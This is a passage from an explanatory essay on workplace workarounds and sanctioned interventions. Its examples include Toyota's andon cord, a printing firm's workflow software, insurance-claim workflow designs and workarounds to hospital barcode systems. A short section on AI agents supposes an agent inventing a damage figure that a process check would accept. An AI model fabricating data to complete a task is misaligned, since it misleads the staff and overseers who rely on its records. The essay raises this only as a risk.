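| 40 | They are still fitting the clip | The worker pulls the cord, with 15 seconds left |
| 48 | The clip is in, and the leader pulls the cord again | The leader arrives and finds that the bolt needs replacing |
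| 55 | The car moves on without a stop | The line stops |
| 80 | The worker is 25 seconds into the next car | The new bolt is in, and the line restarts 25 seconds late |

The damaged bolt holds up everyone on the same segment of the line, but not necessarily the rest of the factory. Suzuki found that Toyota had divided the line into segments, with one to four cars waiting between some of them and eight to 14 between others. Four waiting cars can supply the next segment for 220 seconds, so a 25-second stop would not interrupt it. The Systems Thinker (2010) describes how a problem the team leader cannot solve is escalated, which could eventually bring the plant manager to the spot.

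### Why the line does not stop at once

According to the 1992 booklet, the delay gives the supervisor time to solve the problem and keeps the workstations in step if the line does stop. At the fixed position, workers are between jobs. An immediate stop would interrupt many of them halfway through a task, and they might make mistakes when they resumed it. Restarting also takes time. Liker and Meier compare it to cars moving off one by one when a traffic light turns green.

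The delay also makes a needless pull much less disruptive. Suppose a needless pull does 1 unit of harm, because it only takes up some of the team leader's time, and catching a real defect prevents 99 units. The threshold C/(C + L) from the first section is then 1%, so workers should pull the cord whenever they think the chance of a defect is higher than that. If every pull stopped the line and a needless one did 10 units of harm, the threshold would rise to about 9%.

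The worker has to judge only whether something is wrong with the job, not what caused it or whether it justifies stopping production. According to the Kentucky tour, workers pull the cord when they cannot keep up, when they have a problem with parts or quality, or whenever they need help. The team leader helps correct the problem and judges whether it is solved. If nobody comes, the line stops, so a slow response does not let the car through with the problem unsolved. A leader could still let it through by cancelling the stop too early.

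Workers are also expected to pull the cord. NUMMI, a California plant that Toyota ran jointly with General Motors, told its workers that they were responsible for pulling it when they encountered a problem. A worker who let a known problem pass was therefore failing to do part of the job, whereas Herrmann is concerned with who has permission to intervene.

The system works only if team leaders are free to respond. In 1999 the Kentucky plant had one team leader for every 4.3 workers, compared with one for every 4.7 at Toyota's Tsutsumi plant in Japan. Suzuki attributes the difference to Kentucky's less experienced workers and leaders. Leaders also filled in for absent workers, and on average 12% of the Kentucky plant's production workforce was absent, counting paid leave.

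Takehiko Harada, who wrote a book about the Toyota production chief Taiichi Ohno, warned against giving team leaders routine assembly work just because no lamp is lit. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* reports his view that leaders should use quiet periods to investigate earlier calls and prevent them from recurring. Repeated pulls for the same fault can thus lead to changes, such as to the part or the order of work.

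### From the loom to the cord

Toyota traces the idea to textile machinery. According to Toyota's *production system*, Sakichi Toyoda, the founder of the Toyota group, developed a device in 1896 that stopped a power loom when the crosswise thread (the weft) broke. Without it, a loom keeps producing faulty cloth until somebody notices. The company calls the principle jidoka, which it loosely translates as "automation with a human touch". Because the machines stop themselves, nobody has to watch them.

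The stop cord partly solves the monitoring problem Bainbridge described. A loom can stop itself only for faults its designer built it to detect, whereas a person with a cord can respond to faults nobody anticipated. Tierney's *Big Three play catch-up to Toyota plant prowess* describes a worker at the Kentucky plant who found a patch covering the holes where he was supposed to plug in wiring clips. He pulled the cord, and a quick repair prevented a rattle in the finished car. He noticed the fault without having to watch for it, because he was already working on that part of the car.

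According to Harada, Toyota's first andon was on an engine machining line, where workers pressed a button if they expected to finish late. A yellow light called for help and turned red if the line stopped. Lean Blog cites a timeline that dates Toyota's first andon lights to 1957. Ford had a stop cord much earlier. Edwin Norwood's 1931 book, as summarised by Lean Blog, describes an overhead cord at Ford's River Rouge complex that any worker was free, and expected, to pull. Pulling it stopped the conveyor at once and lit a lamp in a control room. Ford sent a mechanic if the stoppage lasted more than two minutes. Toyota's system instead calls for help first and stops the line only if needed. Toyota's managers studied River Rouge in 1950, but Lean Blog found no proof that they copied the cord.

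### How often workers pull and how often the line stops

Published counts of cord pulls at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, differ by a factor of more than ten. *The triumph of lean production*, a BBC report (Schifferes, 2007), gives 2,000 a week. Tierney, writing for the Detroit News around 2004, gives 2,500 a shift. Miller cites 5,000 a day from Toyota's virtual tour. The last two figures agree if the plant runs two shifts a day, and they imply 25,000 pulls in a five-day week.

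Schifferes does not give a source for his figure or say which part of the plant it covers. It seems more likely to be a count for only part of the plant, or a daily figure reported as a weekly one, than a count of line stops, although he describes a pull as stopping the line. At 2,000 stops a week, there would be about 200 a shift, and Tierney reports only six to eight minutes of stoppages per shift, so each stop would have lasted about two seconds. The higher figures are more credible because two accounts agree on them, although both may come from the same company statement.

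Even 5,000 pulls a day is not many per person. The plant had about 2,000 assembly workers in 1999, and a worker on a 55-second cycle works on about 490 cars in a 7.5-hour shift. If all the pulls came from assembly, each worker pulled the cord two or three times a day, or about once every 200 cars.

None of these accounts gives the number of pulls that stopped the line, but Tierney's figures allow an estimate. If the average stop lasted ten seconds, six to eight minutes of stoppage would mean 36 to 48 stops a shift, fewer than 2% of the pulls. If it lasted a minute, there would have been six to eight stops, or about 0.3%. In either case, the team leader dealt with nearly all calls before the car reached the fixed position.

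Suzuki used a broader measure, the share of planned running time in which the line actually ran. In 1999 this was 96–97%, so the line lost roughly 14 to 18 minutes a shift to causes including equipment faults as well as defects and late work. The figure had been stuck at 90–93% until managers, worried about strain injuries, added 20 stations to a line of 280 to 290 and hired people to staff them. Each worker then had less to do in each cycle, and so made fewer mistakes and fell behind less often. Output per worker did not change, because the time saved made up for the extra staff.

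How often a line stops therefore depends both on how much work managers fit into each cycle and on how readily people pull the cord. Toyota does not aim for a line that never stops. Gary Convis, who managed the Kentucky plant, told Tierney that running 100% of the time was a problem, because real production is never that perfect.

### Two pulls a week at Ford

Schifferes compared Georgetown with Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, where workers pulled their cord only twice a week. He attributed the low number to generations of mistrust between workers and managers. He gave no source for Ford's figure either, and did not say whether both companies counted the same thing. The gap could have several causes, though nobody seriously suggests that Toyota had a thousand times as many problems.

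One possible explanation is that the two plants counted different events. At Toyota, a request for a missing part counts as a pull. If Ford counted only pulls that stopped the line, or if its workers called for help in some other way, Schifferes was comparing Toyota's calls for help with Ford's stoppages. This could explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it. Even if Toyota's stops averaged a full minute, Tierney's figures imply 60 to 80 stops a week, at least 30 times Ford's two.

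Another possible cause is that workers feared blame. Pulling the cord immediately draws attention to the person who did it, whereas a defect that is let through may surface much later and be hard to trace. Workers' own accounts give clearer evidence of pressure to keep producing than of fear. In Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, "Keep the Line Running" Is Still the Message* (2026), the consultant Mark Graban describes reading about 60 anonymous reviews of three Ford plants, none of them the Dearborn truck plant. Several reviewers wrote that output mattered more than quality or that the line had to keep running. Graban acknowledges that the sample is too small and unsystematic to establish how the plants operate. He also thinks people fall silent more often because they have spoken up and nothing happened than out of fear.

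Staffing could explain why nothing happened. Liker, an engineering professor who has long studied Toyota, told Graban that Ford had used former Toyota employees to prepare the Dearborn plant and had created team leaders who were free to answer calls. Ford's finance department then compared Dearborn with a Kentucky plant that built similar trucks without team leaders, and threatened to abolish the role unless it proved worthwhile. Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* reports Liker's view that mistrust was a real cause but not a full explanation. Graban's 2026 article says that the role disappeared, but not whether this happened before the BBC's count.

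Liker also blames Ford's old system of allocating jobs by seniority. Seniority cannot be the whole explanation, because Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, also used it to decide who could transfer. Experienced workers there left assembly for easier departments, and on the second shift of one interior assembly line the average worker had 1.3 years' experience. Inspectors found 1.2 to 1.5 faults per finished car, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 at Tsutsumi. Some of Georgetown's many pulls may therefore have come from inexperienced workers who needed more help.

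The pace and density of work may matter too. The Drive's *Magical Mystery Plant Tour* compared the Dearborn plant with Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan more than a decade after the BBC report. Dearborn's cycle was slightly shorter, at 54 seconds against 60, but Takaoka's workers moved much faster and did more in each cycle, so they would have had more occasion to fall behind and call for help. Dearborn, which made highly profitable pickup trucks, emphasized keeping the line running more than Takaoka did.

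A plant with a low count can still build good cars. General Motors' plant in Oshawa, Canada, won a North American quality award for 2003 while its workers pulled their cords about 17 times a day. A supervisor told Tierney that the plant was aiming for six. The target makes sense if fewer pulls mean fewer problems, but workers can also meet it by not reporting problems.

Fear of blame may have played a part at Dearborn, but the evidence for it is no stronger than for pressure to keep the line running or doubt that anyone would come to help. These causes also reinforce one another, since a worker who pulls the cord when nobody comes has less reason to pull it again. A change within one company would be easier to interpret than a comparison between two companies. Suzuki notes that Toyota abolished the team leader's post in Japan in the 1990s and restored it in the 2000s. Records of pulls and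 response times from before and after each change could show how much workers' use of the cord depends on having someone free to respond.

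## Workflow software and changes to running cases

In the mid-1990s, staff at a British printing company had to use new software that gave them no control comparable to the cord Toyota's assembly workers could pull when a job was going wrong. *Workflow From Within and Without* (Bowers, Button and Sharrock, 1995) describes what happened at three of the company's sites, which printed for a government department. The software, called PRINTFLOW PF2 in the paper, was a workflow system, which orders or records the steps of a job as it passes from one person to the next. The company could not drop it because the department had made such a system a condition of the contract and inspected its reports at monthly audit meetings.

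### How the printers kept jobs moving

The print sites had little control over when work arrived. Some customers wanted copies the same day, while larger jobs had a ten-day limit. Staff dealt with this in four ways:

- They reordered their work. In-trays were in order of delivery date, but an operator might pull out a large routine job to keep a digital copier busy while she scanned and cropped the next few, or while she had lunch.
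- They started early. If a monthly report always had the same cover, they printed the cover before the contents arrived. They also began urgent jobs before anyone had filled in an order form.
- They helped each other. A beep or a change in a machine's pitch told everyone within earshot that a paper tray was running out, and whoever was free refilled it.
- They gave the staff at the customer counter simple jobs that could wait whenever a customer came in. At one site a window separated the counter from the shopfloor, and a glance and a nod through it were enough to pass on a job.

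PF2 recorded work but did not control the machines or prevent anyone from printing. Operators used keypads around the shopfloor to enter their name and the job number when they started a process. When they finished, they entered these again, along with the materials used and wasted. However, the software could record only work that matched its model of printing, in which a job was a series of processes, each with a single operator and each ending before the next began. An operator could work on only one process at a time.

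| What staff did | Why PF2 could not record it properly |
|---|---|
| Started a job before the order arrived | There was no job number to enter |
| Scanned one job while another was printing | An operator with one process open could not start a second |
| Shared a large job among three people | Only one could appear as the operator, so the other two might look idle |
| Took over a colleague's machine at lunchtime | The second operator had to log the work under the first one's name, which made the lunch break disappear |

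Recording jobs also took time. A job with unusual materials could take several minutes to enter. An order for two copies took about as long to record as one for 20,000, so the burden was heaviest on small jobs. Customers at the counter had to wait while staff typed.

The London site tried to keep up by using two of PF2's functions. "Gang job" let operators enter one total for several jobs, and the software divided it equally among them. If an operator combined a two-copy job with a 200-copy job, the record would show 101 copies for each, so London could use the function only for very similar jobs. "Labour charge" let an operator record a second process after finishing it, if she had separately noted when she started. London had worked overtime every week since the contract began. In six months it had cleared its in-trays during the working day only once, after PF2 had been down for three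 days. A single outage is weak evidence that PF2 slowed the work, since fewer orders may have come in that week, but it fits the operators' complaints.

The two northern sites stopped using the keypads. Staff wrote the details on the paper docket that accompanied each job, and at the end of the day or the next morning one administrator typed everything into PF2. The department still got an account of what it was paying for, but the company lost the live view of the shopfloor and the up-to-date stock figures it had also expected from the software.

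### Why a plan cannot settle every step

Earlier work by the anthropologist Lucy Suchman offers another way to understand the untouched keypads, which a manager could see as disobedience. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), she criticised the view, common in artificial intelligence research at the time, that purposeful action consists of carrying out a plan. She argued that people use plans to help them think about what to do, and that the circumstances of the moment shape what they actually do.

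She compared a plan to a map. A mapmaker can leave out most details of the terrain because the traveller will also see the terrain. A plan can likewise be vague because the person acting on it will be able to see things the planner could not foresee. When people later describe what they did, they tend to present it as following the plan and leave out the improvisation. The northern sites' evening records resembled such accounts because the administrator was fitting the day's work into PF2's categories.

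Suchman's main case was a photocopier with a computerised help system. In one session, two users wanted four copies of a multi-page document. Earlier copiers had taken one page at a time, so the users loaded only the first page. The machine could detect paper in the feeder but not that more pages were to follow, and it made four copies of that page. The users then loaded the second page while the machine was waiting for them to remove the original. Neither could proceed, although the users had responded correctly given what they believed, and the machine given what it could detect.

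PF2 had even less information about the print shop, since it received only what people typed. Its rule that staff must register a job before doing it was reasonable for billing but a poor guide to the order of work. Operators who printed a cover early were trying to meet the delivery times the department wanted.

Suchman explains why people have to depart from procedures, but it does not follow that a particular departure is sound. Workers may also be unable to see the danger that a rule guards against. For instance, a clerk who skips the second signature on a payment because the supplier is familiar may be helping a fraud. The department also had good reason to want records, because it needed to check the bills from an outside company it was paying. Bowers and colleagues accept this, and suggest that software like PF2 could even be a reasonable solution if companies included the extra work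 in their bids and everyone understood how staff actually kept jobs moving.

### Why people work around systems

*Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) draws on more than 300 articles to explain how workarounds arise in organisations. It defines a workaround as a change people make to an existing way of working to get past something they see as preventing them from reaching a goal. The obstacle may be a software fault, an unusual case, an established practice or a manager's expectation, and the goal may be personal or the organisation's. The definition excludes mistakes, because nobody makes them in order to overcome an obstacle, and major redesigns, because they change the overall structure of the work.

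Alter traces workarounds to obstacles that hinder people from reaching an agreed goal, and to differences between what the worker, the manager and the customer want. Both can occur together. In Alter's account, a worker who sees a need for a workaround thinks of possible ones, weighs their benefits, drawbacks and risks, and then chooses one or gives up. The choice depends partly on what the worker knows, what the organisation rewards, how likely somebody is to notice, and whether the worker considers the workaround ethical.

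His examples range from helpful to illegal:

- One company's software could not issue a purchase order for zero dollars, so staff entered a price of five dollars when a supplier offered something free.
- Call-centre staff who had to fill in customer details before they could quote an insurance price typed in invented data.
- A hotel chain restricted email attachments to a few megabytes, so employees secretly used the faster network reserved for guests.
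- Social workers under pressure to meet targets logged cases as completed while still reviewing them.
- At a telephone switching station, false alarms had led people to disable the warnings about battery power. This contributed to a failure that grounded flights for 85,000 passengers.
- Some doctors adjusted diagnosis codes that determined how much they were paid.

Many of the other examples come from hospitals, where nurses find ways around barcode scanners. Alter does not try to draw a precise line between workarounds and misconduct, although he says that a technician who records his own error as the customer's is lying. It can also be hard to judge a workaround's effects at the point where it happens. Inventing customer details, for example, speeds up a quote but leaves bad data for whoever uses the records next.

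Alter developed the theory by repeatedly adjusting it to fit published examples, so its fit with them is unsurprising. He found no accounts of workarounds that people considered but never tried. The examples therefore cannot show how often the risk of detection or a worker's conscience prevents a workaround.

### What separates a workaround from an intervention

Herrmann and colleagues compare their idea of intervention with Alter's account of workarounds. They write that a workaround involves something unexpected, whereas designers expect interventions and consider rules for them, even though they cannot foresee what people will change. The same action can therefore be a workaround or an intervention, depending on whether the design provides a way to do it.

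Whether workers make a change inside or outside the system matters because other people rely on what the system shows. When a print operator started a job early, PF2 had no record of it, so a manager looking at the screen would have seen the operator listed as free and more paper in stock than there was. A button for starting a job without an order number would have allowed the same early start while showing that the operator was busy and an order form was still missing.

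Interventions and workarounds are easily confused in online advertising. Facebook lets users hide an advertisement or edit the profile behind the advertising, and Herrmann and colleagues rightly classify both as interventions. They also call it an intervention when people deliberately feed misleading data to companies that track them. By the definition used here, that is a workaround, because the companies do not offer this option and it works only if they do not recognise the data as false.

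#### When everyone tolerates the workaround

The contrast is less clear when a workaround lasts. Alter describes how an improvisation that takes minutes can become a habit over days or weeks, and eventually an official method. In one factory he cites, engineers installed a manual procedure as a temporary fix for a new grinding machine. The operators came to depend on it and stopped the engineers from removing it. Alter asks when a repeated workaround should count as part of the process but leaves the question open.

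By the time the researchers visited, staff at the northern print sites followed their method every day, and entering the dockets was part of an administrator's work. If a workaround had to be unexpected, this method would no longer have been one. Staff had come to accept it as legitimate, but PF2 still had no information about a job while people were working on it, so it could not provide an accurate picture of the work in time for anyone to act on it.

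London's methods show that official software functions do not guarantee accurate records either. The "gang job" function, for example, could record false quantities. "Labour charge" was closer to an intervention because it let operators report work that the normal procedure excluded, though only after doing it. A good intervention interface needs to provide a way to intervene and also keep the system's information accurate.

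A company can turn a tolerated workaround into an intervention by giving the system a way to record it. *Exceptions and Exception Handling in Computerized Information Processes* (Strong and Miller, 1995) describes an electronics manufacturer whose sales staff submitted incomplete orders, against company policy, to meet their targets. The company added a code that marked such an order as "soft". Sales staff could still submit it early, and factory staff now knew that some of the details might be wrong.

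### Which exceptions to eliminate

The manufacturer processed about 100,000 orders a year. Its software was supposed to assign each order to factories and set a shipping date with little human help, but the company employed 100 people to check and correct the results. Strong and Miller interviewed staff, observed the work for eight days and analysed records of about 1,000 orders. They defined an exception as any case that the software could not process correctly without a person, and found eight major types.

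Every order required at least one correction, because the software scheduled only the month of production and a person had to choose the week. The software also assigned parts to the wrong factory in 25–50% of orders. Technical details were unacceptable in 10% of orders and administrative details, such as an address, in 2%. The remaining corrections dealt with requests for priority, problems in fitting the components together, failed transfers to the production computer, and changes to orders.

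Strong and Miller recommend eliminating exceptions that arise because software no longer matches the organisation. The software's factory assignments had been correct when it was new, but the company had since opened and merged plants. Until programmers updated the software, staff had to read every line of every order, because nothing indicated which assignments were doubtful. A separate program that worked out how components fitted together was much easier to work with. It handled 98% of orders correctly and showed technicians why it had failed on the rest.

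Other exceptions came from conflicts between departments, which better programming could not resolve. Sales staff wanted their customers served quickly and had revenue targets to meet. The factory preferred a steady flow of work, although it too would start on incomplete orders when it had little else to do. Customers also changed their minds, and a contract clause forbidding changes in the last 30 days had little force because customers could refuse delivery.

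Managers had written the official policies into the software anyway. It assumed that orders were complete, that the factory dealt with them in order of arrival and that nobody changed them late. The exceptions continued, and the controls made them more expensive to handle. Staff had to resubmit some revised orders as new ones. Strong and Miller conclude that people should handle such exceptions and that designers should make the work easier, for instance by providing the information needed to decide which customers get priority.

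Rarity can also be a reason to leave an exception to people. Suppose, for illustration, that each correction takes five minutes. Correcting an exception that occurs in every order would then take about 8,300 hours a year, while correcting one that occurs in 1% of orders would take 83. If a program to handle either type needed 500 hours of maintenance a year, only the program for the common type would save work. The company seems to have reasoned similarly about two newer programs for choosing factories. One handled about 98% of orders for mid-range products. The other handled only 80% of orders for large systems, which were complex and sold in small numbers. Managers were unhappy with the 80% figure, but the developers and order staff apparently considered it good enough.

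This calculation leaves out the loss of practice that Bainbridge described, a concern Strong and Miller also raise. Experienced staff at this company processed 1.5 times as many orders as novices, partly because they remembered things nobody had written down, such as which customers were important.

Staff also missed exceptions in about 8% of orders, or 8,000 a year, most of which the factory discovered later. Some people were still checking orders from one sales region for problems that had stopped when its management changed. This extra check had no end date, and nobody had reviewed it.

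The study covers a single company, but later research on workarounds draws a similar distinction. *Digital Desire Paths* (Wiesche, Böhm and Schermann, 2024) separates workarounds caused by poor design from those caused by conflicting rules. Earlier studies suggest that redesign can remove the first kind, but that people facing an unresolved conflict are likely to find another workaround. The researchers studied a hospital where doctors moved patient records to private devices and a car manufacturer where engineers shared login details. The car manufacturer's employees talked freely about workarounds only after the researchers turned off the recorder.

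Strong and Miller suggest a better control than the 30-day ban, which would let sales staff change each piece of information until the factory began to act on it. To determine when the factory needed each piece, the software would have to track how far each order had progressed and which steps used which data.

### One insurance claim under three designs

Researchers have built or described several ways for workflow software to accommodate exceptions. A simple invented claim shows how three of them differ. An insurer's normal process has five steps:

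1. A clerk registers the claim.
2. A clerk checks what the policy covers.
3. An adjuster visits the property and enters a figure for the damage.
4. A claims handler decides the payment, using the cover and the damage figure.
5. The insurer pays.

A pipe has burst in a customer's kitchen, but the adjuster can't get there because the roads are flooded. The customer has sent a video and a plumber's estimate.

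#### Rules for anticipated exceptions

Russell, van der Aalst and ter Hofstede (2006), in *Workflow Exception Patterns*, classify rules that designers can write in advance to handle exceptions. A rule can respond to five kinds of event: a task fails, a deadline passes, a person or other resource is unavailable, a signal arrives from outside, or the case violates a constraint. It specifies what happens to the task, whether the case continues, and whether the system should undo earlier work or compensate for it.

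For the kitchen claim, the designers may have written a rule that if an adjuster has not reported within ten days, the software offers the visit to another adjuster and lets the claim continue, without undoing anything. Before applying the rule, the software checks that the deadline has passed and that the visit is unfinished. This works well if the adjuster is ill, but when the roads are flooded, the second adjuster cannot get there either. The claims handler cannot use the video unless somebody anticipated that too. Russell and colleagues assessed eight workflow products and modelling languages and found that only rules for missed deadlines had widespread support.

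#### Checked changes to a running case

*ADEPTflex* (Reichert and Dadam, 1998) describes a system that lets people insert, delete or move steps in one running case without altering the template for the others. If a claims handler tried to delete the adjuster's visit, the system would reject the change because the decision on the claim needs a damage figure and no remaining step supplies one.

In simplified form, the rule is that every step must receive all the data it requires. If In(s) is the data that step s needs and Out(t) is the data that step t writes, then for every step s

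In(s) ⊆ the union of Out(t) over all steps t that are certain to finish before s

The decision needs both the cover and the damage figure. Once the handler removes the visit, the earlier steps supply only the cover, so the condition fails. If the handler also inserts a step called "estimate damage from video" before the decision, and that step writes the damage figure, the condition holds again and the system can accept the change.

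ADEPT also checks how far the case has progressed. It doesn't let anyone delete a visit that has already taken place or insert a step before a decision that has already been made. This is close to the control that Strong and Miller wanted for orders. Another check prevents steps from waiting for each other in a circle, as would happen if the video assessment had to wait for the payment.

Where a process repeats a group of steps, a change can apply to the current round only, much as Herrmann's coffee drinker can change one cup. If the insurer decides to accept videos for all small claims, it needs to change the template and decide what to do with claims already under way. *Correctness Criteria for Dynamic Changes in Workflow Systems* (Rinderle, Reichert and Dadam, 2004) discusses a test based on replaying a case's history. A running claim can move to the new template if the steps already taken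 could also have occurred under it. If the new template required a video, a claim the insurer had decided without one would fail the test and finish under the old template.

#### Case handling

Van der Aalst, Weske and Grünbauer propose organising work around the whole case in *Case Handling* (2005). Staff see all the information about the case and can enter data before the process reaches the step that normally collects it. The steps they can take depend mainly on what information is present. For each step, designers separately specify who may carry it out, who may skip it and who may redo it.

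Here the claims handler skips the visit and enters a damage figure based on the plumber's estimate, which makes the decision step available. The software checks that the handler has the right to skip the visit and that the required fields are filled in. If the plumber later finds that the floor is rotten, someone with the right to redo the decision can reopen it. Redoing a step also means redoing the steps that followed it, so this person also needs the right to redo the payment. The software can reopen the payment step, but the insurer has already paid the original amount and would have to pay the difference.

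| Design | Change to the claim | What the software checks | An error it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception rules | Another adjuster gets the visit | The deadline has passed and the visit is unfinished | The second adjuster cannot get there either |
| ADEPT | A video assessment replaces the visit | Later steps have their data, the change affects only future steps, and no steps wait for each other in a circle | The video shows a different kitchen |
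| Case handling | The handler skips the visit and enters a figure | The handler may skip the step and has filled in the required fields | The figure is a guess |

None of these checks establishes that the damage figure is right. A handler could invent one, as the call-centre staff invented customer details. With ADEPT or case handling, though, the record would show that somebody had replaced or skipped the visit, so a supervisor could find such claims and review them. If the handler had to type a figure into the adjuster's own form, the claim would look like any other.

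The designs also differ in what people must do. Exception rules require no decision from the handler, so they suit frequent, predictable problems. With ADEPT, someone has to understand the process well enough to edit it. Case handling is easier to use, but rights must be assigned sensibly. If everyone may skip every step, the prescribed steps no longer protect anyone, but someone must be able to skip the visit, or the handler will again have to invent a figure.

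PF2's users would have gained only part of what they needed. Case handling could have let them enter details of a job before the order was complete. But the rule that an operator could work on only one process at a time applied to people rather than to the order of steps, so inserting or moving steps would not have removed it. None of the three designs would have reduced the time spent at the keypad, and recording each change of plan could have increased it.

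### Finding workarounds in event logs

Workflow systems store a log of who completed which step and when. In process mining, analysts use software to reconstruct how cases actually ran from these logs. Van der Waal, van de Weerd, Beerepoot and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the SWORD to the Test*, used this approach to search for workarounds in two hospital departments. Their method flags suspicious patterns, such as unusual timing or an unexpected order of steps, and people who know the work then judge whether these are workarounds. It uncovered 11 types of workaround and required little prior knowledge of the processes.

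Such a method would probably have found some of the workarounds at the print sites and missed others. At the northern sites, the log would have shown one administrator entering a whole day's jobs in a single batch, which is easy to spot. But the log would have looked normal when an operator covered a colleague's lunch break under the colleague's name. A log also doesn't show why people did something, so a step missing from it may indicate a workaround, a legitimate exception or somebody forgetting to record the step.

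Once designers know about a workaround, they can use it to improve the system. Wiesche and colleagues call this process "digital desire paths", after the planners' term for tracks people wear into the ground where they prefer to walk. *Workarounds as Generative Mechanisms* reports that workarounds can become official practice or lead to redesign if an organisation has suitable governance. Alter's *A Workaround Design System for Anticipating, Designing, and/or Preventing Workarounds* proposes a tool for identifying and evaluating foreseeable workarounds during system design.

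Managers could also use the logs to discipline workers. In Alter's theory, workers consider the risk of detection when they choose a workaround. More monitoring could therefore deter harmful workarounds, but it could also lead workers to choose ones that leave fewer traces.

### AI agents in business processes

In 2014 Alter raised the research question of when software might be able to devise and carry out workarounds by itself. AI agents have made this a practical question. *AI-Augmented Business Process Management Systems* (Dumas, Fournier, Limonad and colleagues, 2023) proposes letting software decide how a case proceeds within a frame of restrictions. The frame replaces a fixed sequence of steps, so the software could respond to exceptions that nobody had written a rule for.

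Vu, Klievtsova, Leopold and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 business process management practitioners for *Agentic Business Process Management*. The practitioners expected AI agents to improve efficiency, data quality and compliance with rules, but worried about bias, overreliance, security and unclear decisions. The researchers recommend legal and ethical limits, arrangements for people and agents to work together, and a fallback if an agent fails. The interviews record expectations, so they do not show whether agents handle exceptions better than staff do.

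In the kitchen claim, an agent could propose replacing the visit with a video assessment, and a check like ADEPT's could test the new sequence before it took effect. The same check would accept a damage figure the agent made up to complete the claim. An insurer could reduce this risk by requiring each figure to link to its source document and by allowing only a claims handler who has seen the video to skip a visit.

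## Hospital medication systems: workarounds and a block that was hard to override

In Alter's examples, nurses work around barcode scanners. Hospitals introduced these scanners because mistakes at the bedside are hard to catch. A pharmacist may notice a doctor's error in a prescription, but often nobody is there to stop a nurse who picks up the wrong tablets. Other software checks prescriptions earlier, while the doctor is entering them, and warns of problems such as two drugs that are dangerous together. Nurses and doctors can override most of these checks, and often do. But in 2006, for one drug combination, two hospitals in Philadelphia tried a warning that was very hard to get past.

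### How barcode checking works

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, set out the seven steps a nurse should follow:

1. Scan their own identity badge to log in.
2. Collect the drugs from a supply area.
3. Compare the labels with the patient's electronic medication record, which lists what the doctor ordered.
4. Scan the barcode on each drug.
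5. Scan the barcode on the patient's wristband.
6. Give the patient the drugs.
7. Record that the patient has received them.

The software compares the scans with the record to confirm the right patient, drug, dose, time and route (by mouth or into a vein, for example). If something does not match, the software sounds or displays an alert. The nurse can correct the mistake, or override the alert and enter a reason. Nurses can also override the scanning step when a barcode will not scan. Both kinds of override are interventions, and the system logs each one.

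### Fifteen workarounds and their causes

Koppel and colleagues studied a university hospital in the Midwest and four hospitals on the East Coast between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses give drugs, interviewed staff and took part in meetings about the system. At the Midwestern hospital, a team that included one of the researchers listed 202 ways giving drugs could go wrong, 92 of them connected with the barcode system. The researchers also analysed a month of the East Coast hospitals' override records, which contained reasons that an observer could not have seen. Through observation, they found workarounds that left no trace in the records.

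They found 15 types of workaround. Seven leave out a step, such as scanning the wristband or checking the label by eye. In another, the nurse does steps out of order, recording a dose before the patient has swallowed it. The other seven change a step or add one. For instance, a nurse who needs two packets may scan one of them twice and miss that the other contains a different strength. Some nurses muted the alarm to avoid disturbing patients.

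The researchers also identified 31 probable causes. Barcodes were torn, smudged or covered by a label reminding staff to scan them. Batteries failed, so staff charged them continually, which made them fail sooner. If the pharmacy sent a 10 mg tablet for a 20 mg order, the nurse had to record a partial dose, explain it and create an order for the rest, so it was quicker to scan the tablet twice. Technical and organisational problems contributed to all 15 types of workaround, so telling nurses to follow the rules would not have been enough.

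In the month the researchers analysed, nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of the drugs they recorded and 4.2% of the patient checks. The researchers counted an override whenever a nurse recorded a drug without a confirming scan, even if no scan was possible, so the 10.3% is not the share of alarms that nurses ignored. For more than three-quarters of the 31,772 drug overrides, nurses said the barcode would not scan. About 60% of the 6,035 patient overrides involved a missing or unreadable wristband.

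The system also caught mistakes. In a later one-year period, the East Coast hospitals recorded 23,828 alerts after which staff apparently corrected the drug or the patient. That is about 2,000 a month, compared with nearly 38,000 overrides in the month the researchers analysed. Overrides were far more common mostly because scanning so often failed. Without the override, thousands of patients would have had to wait for their drugs because of problems such as torn labels.

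### From a damaged wristband to the wrong patient

Copying wristbands is a workaround that can defeat the check completely. Suppose a patient, Mr Reed, has chewed his wristband until the scanner cannot read it, and the computer cart is too wide for his door. The nurse leaves the cart in the corridor, prints another copy of his barcode and tapes it to the door frame.

At the next round, the nurse scans Mr Reed's tablets and then the copy of his barcode on the door frame. The software confirms that they match and logs an ordinary scan, although scanning a barcode identifies the patient only if it is attached to the patient's wrist. If Mr Reed has moved to another ward that morning and nobody has removed the copy, the nurse may give his tablets to the new patient in his old bed.

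Koppel and colleagues also found copies on carts, clipboards and scanners, and some nurses wore several on their sleeves. Each copy saved time and met the requirement to record a scan. But scanning a copy made the record look normal, which hid the fact that Mr Reed's wristband was unreadable. An official override would have skipped the same check, but the record would have shown the problem, and somebody could have replaced the wristband.

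The study did not measure how often each workaround occurred or how many patients it harmed. Nurses knew the researchers were watching, so they probably followed the rules more closely than usual. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* later used disguised observation in four Dutch hospitals. The 2025 review *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* still lists missing barcodes, unreliable networks and a poor fit with clinical work among the obstacles to barcode checking.

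Koppel and colleagues do not consider every workaround a mistake. Giving an urgent drug without stopping to scan it may be the right decision. Their main recommendation is to make following the procedure easier than avoiding it, with rare exceptions. Reliable batteries and a cart that fits through the door would help Mr Reed more than a stricter rule about scanning.

### How often doctors override drug alerts

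Software that checks prescriptions has a different problem. The scan usually works, but the doctor disagrees with the warning or does not read it. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of warnings about drug combinations and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of the warnings, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

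The override rate can be even higher when all medication alerts are included. Schneider, Punjani and colleagues (2026) report in *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* that software at a hospital in Hamilton, Canada, displayed 850,672 medication alerts in 2023, about 2,300 a day, and that staff overrode 98% of them. They tested whether the hospital's records were accurate enough for research and did not judge whether the overrides were justified.

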